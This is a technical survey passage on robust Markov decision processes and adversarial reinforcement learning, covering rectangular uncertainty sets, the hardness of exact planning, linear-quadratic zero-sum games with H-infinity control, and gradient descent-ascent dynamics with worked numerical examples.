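The two kinds of rectangularity correspond to two kinds of stochastic game. An (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP is a turn-based game. The learner chooses an action a in state s, and the adversary then chooses the transition probabilities for (s,a). Each step of the MDP takes two moves in the game, so the discount factor per move is √γ. An s-rectangular robust MDP with a convex uncertainty set is a simultaneous-move game, like Shapley's. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities for all actions in the current state without seeing which action the learner has drawn, so the learner can benefit from randomizing.

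Players in a stochastic game may react to the opponent's past choices, which the adversary in the basic robust MDP cannot do. With discounting and the conditions above, this makes no difference, because neither player needs memory. It can matter for other objectives, such as long-run average reward, where good play in a simultaneous game may have to use the opponent's past choices. Results about those games therefore do not carry over directly to robust MDPs.

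Grand-Clément also examines adversaries that choose a new kernel at every step. If the adversary sees the current state and action before choosing, any uncertainty set is equivalent to the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. If it sees only the state, the set is equivalent to the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. In both cases some memoryless policy is optimal. Letting the adversary change the kernel at every step therefore simplifies planning, although it can lower the return that the learner can guarantee.

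An adversary that must choose before it sees the current state can gain by changing the transition kernel over time. Suppose there are two states and the learner has no decisions to make, earning 1 whenever the state stays the same. One kernel always leads to the first state, the other always leads to the second, and the adversary may use either one or any mixture of the two. By alternating between them, it changes the state at every step and holds the return to 0. If it must use the same mixture at every step, the learner's expected discounted return is at least about 4.99 at γ = 0.9.

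### When the learner can identify the kernel

In the example with the good and the bad state, suppose p must be 0 or 1. The uncertainty set then contains only two kernels, and under each, one action always leads to the good state. The set is still s-rectangular, because only one state has uncertain transitions, but it is no longer convex.

The best policy without memory is still the coin, worth 2.37. A learner with memory can flip the coin once and see where it ends up. If it reaches the good state, it repeats the same action forever; if not, it switches to the other one. Only the first visit is then left to chance, and the return is

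$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx 4.29.$$

A learner that knew p from the beginning would get 4.74. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29, because at the first visit the chances of success under the two kernels add up to 1.

| What the adversary may choose | Best guarantee without memory | Best guarantee with memory |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1, once and for all | 2.37 | 4.29 |
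| p = 0 or p = 1, again at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Any p from 0 to 1, once and for all | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| The row for each action separately | 0 | 0 |

Memory is useless in the third case because the adversary can choose p = 1/2, which makes both actions equally good and leaves nothing to learn. A designer who adds the values between 0 and 1 only to make the set convex gives up almost half of the guarantee. Whether this is reasonable depends on what p represents. If a motor has two possible wirings, one for each kernel, p = 1/2 describes a motor whose wiring is chosen at random before every command. Grand-Clément proves more generally that when nature draws a new kernel at every step, independently of the past, only the average kernel affects the return.

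### One unknown that affects several states

Rectangularity fails when one unknown affects several states, as floor friction does for a walking robot. Grand-Clément gives a small example of what goes wrong. The learner makes one decision, in state A or in state B, and the adversary picks a number p from 0 to 1 that applies to both. In A, the best action earns 1 − p on average. In B, the learner can stop and earn 0, or gamble and earn 2p − 1 on average.

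If the learner is sure to start in B, it should stop, since the gamble earns −1 when p = 0. But suppose a fair coin decides between A and B. A learner that always stops in B can guarantee only 0, because the adversary sets p = 1 and leaves nothing to earn in A. If it gambles half the time in B, its expected return is

$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14$$

for every p. The gamble does well exactly when A does badly, so it works as insurance.

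The right action in B therefore depends on whether the learner might have started in A. The robust Bellman equation can't express this, because it gives each state a single value regardless of how the process began. Applying it anyway lets the adversary set p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, which gives a guarantee of 0 instead of 1/4. This is still a valid lower bound, because the equation only gives the adversary extra freedom, but it assumes the floor can be slippery in one place and rough in another, when the designer knows it is the same throughout.

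Grand-Clément proves that, for a closed, convex uncertainty set, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. Because the theorem covers all rewards at once, a weaker condition may be enough for a particular family of problems. One candidate is a set in which every row of the transition matrix mixes a few shared distributions, or factors, in known proportions, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. In general, even a single factor can force the policy to use memory, but such sets can avoid this problem when the reward does not depend on the next state.

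### How hard exact planning is

If only the rewards are uncertain, computing the worst case of a fixed policy is usually easy, because the return is linear in the rewards. Uncertain transition probabilities are harder to handle because the same probabilities apply repeatedly and their effects multiply. If the uncertainty set is rectangular, the Bellman equation splits the problem into a separate one for each state. Without rectangularity, the problem can be NP-hard, as Grand-Clément shows by adapting an argument from Joel Goh and coauthors.

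The argument starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether n towns, connected by some one-way roads, have a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the learner has only one action. The process starts in a home town, and the learner earns 1 whenever the process is there. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities, using only existing roads, and tries to keep the process away from home. The transition probabilities into each town, like those out of it, must sum to 1, which links the adversary's choices in different states.

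Because of this condition, the process spends equal time in each town it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits home is at most n steps. Discounting makes irregular gaps between visits worth more to the learner than regular ones with the same average. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), with equality only if every gap is exactly n steps, which requires a round trip through all n towns. For four towns and γ = 0.9, this bound is about 2.91. If the roads allow only round trips between pairs of towns, the return is 5.26. Anyone who could always compute the worst-case return exactly could therefore determine whether a round trip through all the towns exists.

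Finding the best policy can be hard even when evaluating each policy is easy. Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, considers an adversary that chooses between only two kernels before the first step. Over a fixed number of steps, the learner minimises cost and the adversary maximises it. Evaluating a policy only requires computing its cost under each kernel.

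In Li's first construction, each round t has a positive whole number wₜ, and the learner chooses left or right. Under one kernel, left incurs a loss of wₜ and right incurs none; under the other, the losses are reversed. A deterministic policy without memory therefore splits the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case loss is the larger of their sums. For 5, 4, 3 and 2, the best split is 5 + 2 and 4 + 3, which gives a worst-case loss of 7. Finding the best such policy would show whether the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, which is an NP-complete problem.

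Flipping a coin in every round would avoid the difficulty, since the expected cost is half the total under either kernel. Li's second construction rules this out by making a learner that has just incurred wₜ choose left or right again, with an extra cost of 1 if it picks the same side. A deterministic learner knows which side it chose and picks the other. A memoryless learner that randomises its first choice can't tell which side it chose, so it risks the extra cost under at least one kernel. Finding the best randomised policy is therefore NP-hard as well, and Li notes that gradient methods can also fail on problems with two kernels.

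Both constructions depend on the learner having no memory. A learner that remembers its first move and the state that followed knows which kernel it faces, and can avoid all costs from the second round on. Li excludes such policies because the memory needed to store them can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The theorem therefore shows that the best memoryless policy is hard to find, and on these problems that policy is also a poor choice.

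Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, study (s,a)-rectangular sets in which each transition probability may differ from its estimate by at most δ. They prove that, for any fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration finds an exact solution in strongly polynomial time. This algorithm alternates between computing the worst-case values of the current policy and switching to the actions that look best under those values. Strongly polynomial time means that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of states and actions, not on how many digits the rewards and probabilities have, and that the intermediate numbers stay manageable in size.

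The adversary's part of each step is fast to compute. It sorts the next states by value and moves probability from the best to the worst until one of them reaches its limit, then continues with the next best or next worst. Suppose five next states are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, each with estimated probability 0.2, and each probability can change by at most δ = 0.1. The adversary moves 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the one worth 2, and another 0.1 from the state worth 8 to the one worth 4. The average falls from 6 to 4.8. For n next states, the computation time grows as n log n, mostly because of the sorting.

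An earlier paper claimed a polynomial bound by citing a theorem about turn-based games. Asadi and colleagues point out that translating the problem into such a game requires a separate adversary action for every corner of the uncertainty set. With 20 next states and a small δ, the set for one row can have 184,756 corners. Their proof instead tracks how much the adversary could still gain by moving probability between pairs of next states. Linear programming, the usual way to solve an ordinary MDP exactly, has a similar problem here. Grand-Clément's linear programme for (s,a)-rectangular sets has a block of variables for every deterministic policy, or more than a million blocks for 20 states with two actions each.

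Under the new bound, the amount of computation can still grow as γ approaches 1. The bound does not cover s-rectangular sets, and no result of this kind could cover all of them, because the optimal policy for some of these sets uses an irrational probability, such as √3 − 1. An algorithm that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides rational numbers can approach such a policy but never reach it.

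## Linear systems with quadratic costs

An uncertainty set puts a hard limit on what the adversary can do. In the linear-quadratic game, the adversary may apply a disturbance of any size, but the objective includes a penalty that grows with the square of that size. The states are vectors of real numbers, such as angles and speeds, so no table can list a value for each one. The game still has an exact solution, which researchers can use to check whether a gradient method finds the right policy.

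### A price on disturbances

The next state depends linearly on the current state x, the learner's action u and the disturbance w:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t .$$

Control theorists usually count costs instead of rewards. The learner therefore minimises, and the adversary maximises, the total

$$\sum_{t}\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t-\beta^2\|w_t\|^2\big),$$

and the return J is this total with its sign reversed. The matrices Q and R set the cost of being away from the target state, 0, and the cost of effort. The adversary pays β² per unit of squared disturbance, which works like the penalty that Morimoto and Doya put on their disturber. There is no discounting.

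Suppose the system starts at the target, and the learner has a policy against which no disturbance makes the total positive. Then every disturbance satisfies

$$\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\big)\;\le\;\beta^2\sum_t\|w_t\|^2 ,$$

so β limits how strongly the system can amplify disturbances into costs. H∞ control looks for policies with a small β. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard set out this link between H∞ control and games in a 1995 book. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, use their results to show that there is a critical β, below which the adversary can drive the cost as high as it likes against any policy. They recommend staying somewhat above it, because the policy that achieves the smallest β can be too sensitive to errors in the model.

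The same policy also solves a problem that has no adversary. If w is random Gaussian noise, the robust policy minimises

$$2\beta^2\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\,\text{cost}/(2\beta^2)}\big],$$

where the cost no longer includes the payment for w. The exponential gives extra weight to expensive runs, and a smaller β increases that weight. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) combines the two kinds of disturbance. With random noise alone, its problem is the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, and with only an adversary of limited average power, it is the H∞ problem. To solve the mixed case, it first replaces the limit on power with a price.

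### A system with one state variable

Let x be a robot's distance from the middle of a corridor, u its correction and w a shove, with

$$x'=x+u+w,\qquad \text{cost}=x^2+u^2-\beta^2w^2 .$$

If the total cost from x onward is Px² for some number P, then

$$Px^2=\min_u\max_w\big\{x^2+u^2-\beta^2w^2+P(x+u+w)^2\big\}.$$

The coefficient of w² is P − β². If P is greater than β², larger shoves always pay off and the maximum is infinite. If P is smaller, the adversary's best shove is P(x + u)/(β² − P), and the two terms containing w add up to M(x + u)², where 1/M = 1/P − 1/β². The learner's best action is then u = −Kx with K = M/(1 + M), and the total comes to (1 + K)x², so P = 1 + K. Eliminating M and K leaves P² − P = 1/(1 − 1/β²), and therefore

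$$P=\frac12+\sqrt{\frac14+\frac{1}{1-1/\beta^2}},\qquad K=P-1 .$$

Without an adversary (β infinite), K is 0.618. It rises to about 0.758 at β² = 4 and approaches 1 as β² falls to the critical value of 2, where P = β². For β² below 2, the formula still gives a value for P, for example 2.30 at β² = 1.5, but this exceeds β², so the maximum over w is infinite.

With several state variables, P becomes a matrix, and the same steps lead to the generalised algebraic Riccati equation,

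$$P=Q+A^\top P\Big[I+\big(BR^{-1}B^\top-\beta^{-2}CC^\top\big)P\Big]^{-1}A .$$

In the scalar case, the expression in braces is convex in u and concave in w as long as P stays below β², so the order of moves within a step doesn't matter.

The next table compares three fixed policies. Costs are per unit of the squared starting distance.

| K | Cost without shoves | Worst case at β² = 4 | Worst case at β² = 3 | Critical β² for this K |
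|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.62 | 1.92 | unbounded | 3.618 |
| 0.758 | 1.67 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.74 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |

When nobody pushes the robot, the robust policy for β² = 4 has a quadratic cost only about 3% higher than the ordinary optimum, while K = 1 has a cost 24% higher.

The critical values in the last column come from an attack in which the adversary applies a disturbance of w = 1 at every step. The robot settles where its correction cancels the disturbance, at x = 1/K and u = −1, and the cost per step is 1 + 1/K². If β² is less than this, the adversary gains at every step and the total grows without limit. For the ordinary optimum, K = 0.618, the robot settles at x = 1.618 and the cost per step is 2.618 + 1 = 3.618. The worst-case cost of this policy is therefore unbounded for every β² below 3.618, although other policies have a finite worst-case cost for β²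 down to 2.

Values of K above 1 don't help, because the robot overshoots and the adversary can exploit this by alternating left and right shoves. At K = 1.2, the learner's cost under alternating shoves is 3.81 per unit of squared disturbance.

### Why the starting policy matters

At β² = 3, an adversary trained against the policy K = 0.618 has no best response, because stronger disturbances keep raising the cost. This makes the policy a poor place to start training, even though it is stabilising, meaning that the state shrinks to 0 when there is no disturbance, and is optimal in that case.

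If the players take turns computing full best responses, they can turn a robust policy into a fragile one in two updates. With β² still at 3, the policy K = 1 returns the robot to the middle in one step, so a shove of w adds 2w² to the learner's cost and 3w² to the adversary's penalty. The adversary's best response is therefore to do nothing. The learner's best response to that is K = 0.618, against which the adversary can do unlimited damage.

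Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, found both problems in a widely used training scheme that alternates between the learner and the adversary. Their example is

$$x'=2.7x-0.45u-0.15w$$

with cost x² + u² and a price of 2.07 per unit of squared disturbance. They started from a policy that shrinks the state to 63% of its size at each step when there is no disturbance. Against a constant disturbance of 1, however, this policy pays about 3.64 per step. When they trained the adversary, the system became unstable, even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

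They then started from a robust policy, u = 6.6x, and let the adversary learn its best response, w = 2.56x. When they froze the adversary and trained the learner, the learner destabilised the system. The frozen adversary incurs a penalty of about 13.6 per unit of squared state, regardless of the learner's policy. By weakening its control to about u = 2.9x, the learner can keep the state from decaying to zero at a cost to itself of only about 9.5 per unit. A growing state therefore improves the learner's objective, although an adversary that could adapt would not keep incurring the penalty.

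The worst-case cost stays moderate as a policy approaches the point where it loses its robustness. In the corridor at β² = 3, the lowest worst-case cost is 1.82. As K falls towards 0.707, the worst-case cost rises only to 2.12, but below 0.707 it is infinite. In the ordinary regulator problem, the cost grows without limit as a policy approaches instability, so a method that keeps lowering the cost can't cross the boundary. In the worst-case problem, a single step can cross the boundary from a point where the cost is still moderate.

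Their remedy uses the H∞ norm, which measures the largest possible amplification of the disturbance. In the corridor, for K up to 1, the squared norm is (1 + 1/K²)/β², where β² is the penalty on the disturbance, and a policy is robust if this is below 1. Starting from a stabilising policy, they reduce the norm in small steps until the policy is robust, and only then train against the adversary. In their example, this made the first failed run succeed, and training then converged even when the players alternated single steps. If the model is unknown, the method must estimate the norm from data.

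### Nested methods that converge

*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) gave the first proof that policy-gradient methods find the equilibrium. The cost is in general neither convex in the learner's matrix K nor concave in the adversary's matrix L, so a zero gradient alone does not guarantee an equilibrium. Each player's gradient is a product of two matrices. One measures how much the state varies in each direction, and it is invertible if the starting states are varied enough. Where the gradient is zero, the other matrix must therefore be zero, which is the condition that the player's matrix satisfies in the solution of the Riccati equation. If the pair (K, L) is also stabilising, P is positive definite and a further technical condition holds, the point is the Nash equilibrium.

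Their algorithm puts the adversary in the outer loop. For each adversary policy L, the learner computes its best response by solving an ordinary regulator problem, and the adversary then takes one gradient step. This reverses the roles in the Stackelberg formulation but leads to the same policy because the game has a saddle point. After each step, a projection moves L back into a set where the adversary's penalty for the disturbance is always less than the learner's cost for the state. Otherwise, the learner could lower its total cost by letting the state grow while L is fixed.

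The average squared size of the projected gradient steps falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps. Near the equilibrium, convergence is faster, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Convergence to the equilibrium is guaranteed only if the projection has no effect there. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Bu, Ratliff and Mesbahi, 2019) removed the projection, but its main algorithm assumes that a subroutine solves the inner problem exactly.

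Zhang, Hu and Başar put the learner in the outer loop, as a Stackelberg leader. The adversary computes its full best response to the learner's current policy K, the learner updates K by one small step, and the adversary starts again from zero disturbance. They prove that if the first policy is robust and the steps are small enough, every later policy is also robust, and K converges to the equilibrium at a rate of 1/N, where N is the number of outer steps.

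Their proof uses the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the matrix that measures how much the state varies. Zhang and colleagues explain that a small ordinary gradient step lowers the cost averaged over starting states but may raise it for some of them. A small natural gradient step lowers the worst-case cost from every starting state or leaves it unchanged. Robustness requires P to be small enough in every direction in which the adversary can push, so a step that doesn't increase P in any direction preserves robustness.

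Even when the starting policy meets the robustness condition, training is slow if it does so by only a small margin. One simulation, with three state variables and five time steps, used natural-gradient steps for the learner about a twelfth as large when this margin was reduced from 0.50 to 0.02.

Solving the inner problem completely takes a lot of computation, so Zhang, Hu and Başar also tried gradient schemes that don't. Updating both players at once often worked when the initial policy was robust, but taking a fixed number of adversary steps for each learner step sometimes failed even then.

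### Learning without a model

If A, B and C are unknown, a program can estimate the gradient from trial runs. It changes the policy slightly in a random direction, measures the cost and multiplies the direction by that cost. The average of these products over many directions, suitably scaled, approximates the gradient. Each estimate is noisy because a small change in the policy has a small effect compared with the total cost.

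Zhang and colleagues gave the first bound on the number of samples needed for the robust problem with a fixed number of time steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the adversary's inner problem needs on the order of ε⁻² samples for accuracy ε, and the learner's outer loop needs on the order of ε⁻⁵, not counting the samples used in the inner loops. In the master's thesis *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*, Wu (2023) puts the total at ε⁻⁹, so halving ε takes about 512 times as many samples.

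The original algorithm needs so many samples partly because it recomputes the adversary's best response for every small change to the learner's policy. *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2023) reduces the total to ε⁻³ with fewer of these computations and a tighter analysis. It also reaches ε⁻² by measuring the cost at two policies for each random direction, but this requires a stronger assumption about sampling. The journal version, *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Wu, Barakat and colleagues, 2025), achieves ε⁻² with one measurement per direction, so halving ε takes about four times as many samples.

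The 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues also strengthens the convergence result. Earlier work bounded the average gradient over all steps, which does not guarantee that the last policy is good. The new paper proves that, with exact gradients, the last policy converges from any robust initial policy, and the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

Another approach estimates the system's matrices and solves the Riccati equation for the estimate. However, the estimated system may have no robust solution even if the true one does. Wang, Sun and Malikopoulos (2026) address this in *An Online Learning Approach for Two-Player Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*. Their algorithm keeps a model that is known to have a robust solution, and at each update moves it towards the new estimate only as far as it can while ensuring that a robust solution still exists. The total cost after T steps exceeds T times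 the equilibrium cost per step by at most an amount proportional to √T. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) earlier obtained a similar rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the learner against any fixed linear policy in *Provably Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Competitive Linear Quadratic Systems*.

The 2026 result requires a suitable initial model and enough variation in the states and both players' actions to identify the system. The algorithm also chooses the adversary's actions, which is reasonable in a simulator, but the theorem does not cover learning against an independent adversary.

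Data can sometimes determine the robust policy without determining P. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves exactly when this happens for continuous-time linear systems and gives an algorithm that learns both players' policies without estimating P.

### Minimising the amplification directly

All of these methods fix the price β², or an equivalent setting, in advance. A designer may instead want the policy with the smallest amplification. In the corridor, this means minimising the critical β² for K, which is

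$$1+\frac{1}{K^2}\quad\text{for }0<K\le1,\qquad \frac{1+K^2}{(2-K)^2}\quad\text{for }1\le K<2 .$$

Constant disturbances give the first expression, and alternating disturbances give the second. The two are equal at the minimum, K = 1, where the slope jumps from −2 to 6. The gradient does not shrink as K approaches 1, so an ordinary gradient method can keep jumping across the minimum. With several state variables, the function may also be nonconvex.

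When the learner observes the whole state, every stationary point of this nonconvex problem is a global minimum, with "stationary" defined to allow for kinks. Wang and Tang (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization with Convex Liftings*, derive this from the fact that adding some variables and changing coordinates makes the problem convex. Their algorithm uses only differences between measured costs, and repeatedly solves an easier problem that penalises moving far from the current policy. To come within ε of the smallest possible amplification, it needs on the order of nₓnᵤε⁻³ evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, where nₓ and nᵤ are the numbers of state variables and actions. For Morimoto and Atkeson's walking robot, which has ten state variables and four torques, nₓnᵤ is 40, the number of entries in a linear policy. The bound assumes that each evaluation returns the exact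 worst-case cost, which trial runs can only estimate.

The problem is harder when the learner sees only some measurements and needs internal memory to estimate what it cannot observe. Soleymani and Jaillet (2026), in *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth $H_\infty$ Output-Feedback Policy Search*, extend the guarantees to this case. They prove that, within suitable bounded sets of policies, the amplification at any ε-stationary point is within a constant multiple of ε of the best. This turns earlier results about reaching nearly stationary points into rates for reaching nearly optimal policies.

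### What carries over to nonlinear systems

The bound on amplification can be defined for any system, and Morimoto and Doya trained a pendulum controller to meet it. Zhang, Hu and Başar note that the disturbance in the linear game may be any function of the state, even a nonlinear one. A designer can therefore approximate a nonlinear system by a linear one and treat the error as a disturbance. Suppose the robot in the corridor follows x′ = x + u + g(x), where g is unknown but |g(x)| is at most c|x|. With u = −Kx and K at most 1, the robot's next distance from the middle is at most (1 − K + c)|x|, so it returns to the middle whenever c is less than K. The ordinary optimum therefore works for errors of up to just under 62% of the distance, and K = 1 works for any error under 100%.

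This reasoning only applies where the error stays within its limit. Zhang, Yang and Başar therefore say that linearising a system gives insight into its local behaviour. In a linear system with a robust policy, the state returns to 0 after any single shove, however hard. A walking robot may behave almost linearly after a light shove, but a hard one can knock it over, and the linear policy is useless once it has fallen.

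The exact solution depends on the linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Without them, the best policy need not be linear, the value function need not be quadratic, and a point with zero gradient need not be an equilibrium. The order of moves can matter again, because the cost in the one-step game may no longer be convex in one player's action and concave in the other's.

Even without an adversary, computing policies for nonlinear systems raises difficulties that do not arise for linear ones. *On the Convergence of the Policy Iteration* (Ehring, Azmi and Haasdonk, 2025) studies policy iteration for nonlinear systems. Evaluating each policy requires solving a differential equation for its cost, and the solution must exist and be smooth enough to improve the policy in the next step. When the computation covers only a bounded region of states, the current policy must also keep the system inside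 that region. Ehring, Azmi and Haasdonk argue that earlier studies largely overlooked these conditions.

Training against too strong an adversary is also a risk in nonlinear systems. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable policy. Such an adversary can destabilise the system during training, bias the data the learner collects and leave the final policy less robust.

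## Gradient methods for a learner and an adversary

The Riccati equation gives researchers an exact answer for the linear-quadratic game, but neural policies have no such equation. The learner's policy is then a network with parameters θ, the adversary's is a network with parameters ψ, and the simplest way to train them is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). Both players take gradient steps on the same return, in opposite directions:

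$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\psi),\qquad \psi\leftarrow\psi-\tau\eta\,\nabla_\psi J(\theta,\psi).$$

Here η is the learner's learning rate, and the adversary's learning rate is τη. With small steps, setting τ = 10 has much the same effect as taking ten adversary steps for every learner step. GDA takes little computation per step because it needs only first derivatives. However, it can cycle forever, move away from a good policy or converge to a bad one, and all three can happen even in games with one parameter per player.

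### Circling around an equilibrium

Let the return be J = xy, where the learner chooses x to maximize J and the adversary chooses y to minimize it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Suppose the players start at x = 1 and y = 0 with equal learning rates. Since x is positive, the adversary lowers y. Once y is negative, the learner lowers x until it is negative too. The adversary then raises y, and when y becomes positive the learner raises x again, completing a loop around the equilibrium.

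They also end up farther from it, because each step changes the squared distance to

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With η = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by about 37%. Smaller steps reduce the drift, and in the limit of infinitely small steps the path is a circle. A faster adversary changes the circle to an ellipse, but the players still don't converge. If they alternate, so that the adversary responds to the learner's new x, the distance stays bounded for any η below 2, but again they don't converge.

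The average of the points on the path does better than the last point. Each learner step changes x by ηy, so the average of y over T steps is the total change in x divided by ηT. With η = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the distance from zero grows by 65%, but the averages of x and y are both within 0.03 of zero. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) cites many proofs that such averages converge when the objective is convex in the minimising player's variable and concave in the maximising player's. These results help little with neural networks, because averaging the parameters of two good policies can produce a bad one, as in the example of the robot that can pass a pillar on either side.

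### The gradient of a worst-case return

In the circling game, the learner always responds to an adversary that is about to move. One remedy is to solve the adversary's problem before every learner step and follow the gradient of the worst-case return,

$$\varphi(\theta)=\min_{\psi\in\Psi}J(\theta,\psi).$$

Danskin's theorem, which the mathematician John Danskin published in the 1960s, gives the slope of φ. It assumes that Ψ is compact and that J and its gradient in θ are continuous. The slope in a direction v is then

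$$\varphi'(\theta;v)=\min_{\psi\in\Psi^*(\theta)}v\cdot\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\psi),$$

where Ψ\*(θ) is the set of worst responses to θ. If there is only one worst response ψ\*, then φ is differentiable and its gradient is simply ∇θJ(θ,ψ\*). The learner can differentiate as though the adversary's parameters were constants. When ψ\* lies in the interior of Ψ, the reason is that J is flat in ψ at its minimum, so a small shift in the adversary's response has no first-order effect on the return.

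Suppose that y must lie between −1 and 1 in the game J = xy. The worst-case return is then φ(x) = −|x|. For positive x, the worst response is y = −1 and the gradient is −1, so the learner moves towards 0. At x = 0, every y is a worst response and φ has a kink, so it has no gradient there. A learner with a fixed step size eventually oscillates within one step of 0 instead of spiralling outward. The theorem needs the limits on y. In the corridor at β² = 3, the adversary has no best response to the policy K = 0.618, so there is no worst-case gradient.

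In practice the adversary solves its problem only approximately. Suppose J has curvature of at least μ in ψ, and moving ψ by a distance e changes the learner's gradient by at most Le. An adversary that gets within ε of the lowest return is then within √(2ε/μ) of the best response, so the learner's gradient is off by at most L√(2ε/μ). Making the gradient ten times more accurate may therefore require reducing ε by a factor of a hundred.

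Without such curvature, an almost optimal response can reverse the gradient. At x = 0.01 in the game J = xy, the response y = 1 gives a return within 0.02 of the worst case, but a gradient of +1 instead of −1. Jin and colleagues show that if every inner solution is within ε of the minimum, the expected squared gradient norm of a smoothed version of φ, at a randomly chosen step, is at most the sum of a term proportional to 1/√T and 4ℓε. Here T is the number of learner steps and ℓ bounds how fast the gradient of J can change. Reducing the 4ℓε term requires more accurate inner solutions, since it does not depend on T.

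This bound assumes that the adversary gets close to the global minimum. A gradient-trained adversary may stop at a local one, and another example from Jin and colleagues shows what can follow. With the signs reversed to fit a learner that maximises, it is

$$J(x,y)=\cos y-0.2\,xy .$$

Let y lie between −2π and 2π. The learner's best choice is x = 0, where the worst cases are y = π and y = −π, both with a return of −1. But if the adversary is at y = π, the learner's gradient is about −0.63, so the learner moves to negative x. The adversary stays in its local minimum near π. By the time x = −1, the return against this adversary has risen to −0.39, so training appears to improve the policy, but the worst-case return, near y = −3.34, has fallen to −1.65.

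### Local Stackelberg points

Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general even when the adversary's problem is easy, so theorists settle for a local target. Jin and colleagues define it in two parts. The adversary's parameters ψ\* must be a local minimum of J(θ\*,ψ), and θ\* must be a local maximum of the return when the adversary may respond anywhere within a small enough distance of ψ\*. In terms of derivatives, a strict local Stackelberg point satisfies

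$$\nabla_\theta J=0,\quad \nabla_\psi J=0,\quad \nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J\succ0,\quad \nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J-\nabla^2_{\theta\psi}J\,(\nabla^2_{\psi\psi}J)^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\psi\theta}J\prec0 .$$

Here ≻ 0 means that the return curves upward in every direction, and ≺ 0 means that it curves downward in every direction. The last matrix is the return's curvature for the learner when the adversary's response is taken into account.

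A strict local Nash point satisfies the first three conditions, but the fourth becomes ∇²θθJ ≺ 0, where ∇²θθJ is the curvature of the return in the learner's parameters with the adversary held fixed. The term subtracted in the Stackelberg condition is positive semidefinite because the adversary's response can only lower the return. Every strict local Nash point is therefore also a strict local Stackelberg point, but the converse does not hold in general.

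Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, independently arrived at the same conditions and extended them to general-sum games. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets the leader's problem at such a point as robust optimisation against infinitesimal changes. This guarantee is much weaker than the worst-case bound v, because a distant ψ may do far more harm. Jin and colleagues also prove that some games have no local Stackelberg point.

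The difference between the two kinds of point shows up in the game

$$J(\theta,\psi)=\theta^2+2\theta\psi+\tfrac12\psi^2 .$$

At the origin both gradients are zero, and the adversary's curvature is 1. If the adversary stays at ψ = 0, the return is θ², so the learner gains by moving in either direction and the origin is not a Nash point. But the adversary's best response to θ is ψ = −2θ, which makes the return −θ², so a learner that expects this response does best at θ = 0. The fourth condition confirms this, since 2 − 2 × 2 = −2.

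### How much faster the adversary must learn

With infinitely small steps, GDA on this game follows

$$\dot\theta=2\theta+2\psi,\qquad \dot\psi=-\tau(2\theta+\psi).$$

The learner moves towards the best policy, at the origin, only when ψ is more than halfway from 0 to the adversary's best response. At θ = 1, for example, the best response is −2. The learner's gradient is +0.4 when ψ = −0.8, which moves it away from the origin, and −0.4 when ψ = −1.2, which moves it towards the origin.

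A linear system with two variables converges exactly when its matrix has a negative trace and a positive determinant. Here the trace is 2 − τ and the determinant is 2τ, so GDA converges only if τ exceeds 2. Real training takes steps of finite size, which adds a second limit.

| τ | Path with infinitely small steps | Learner's η must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spirals outward | No η works |
| 2 | Closed ellipse | No η works |
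| 3 | Spirals inward | 0.17 |
| 10 | Spirals inward | 0.40 |
| 20 | Converges without spiralling | 0.13 |
| 100 | Converges without spiralling | 0.021 |

A very fast adversary is also costly, because its own steps overshoot unless η is small, and then the learner makes little progress.

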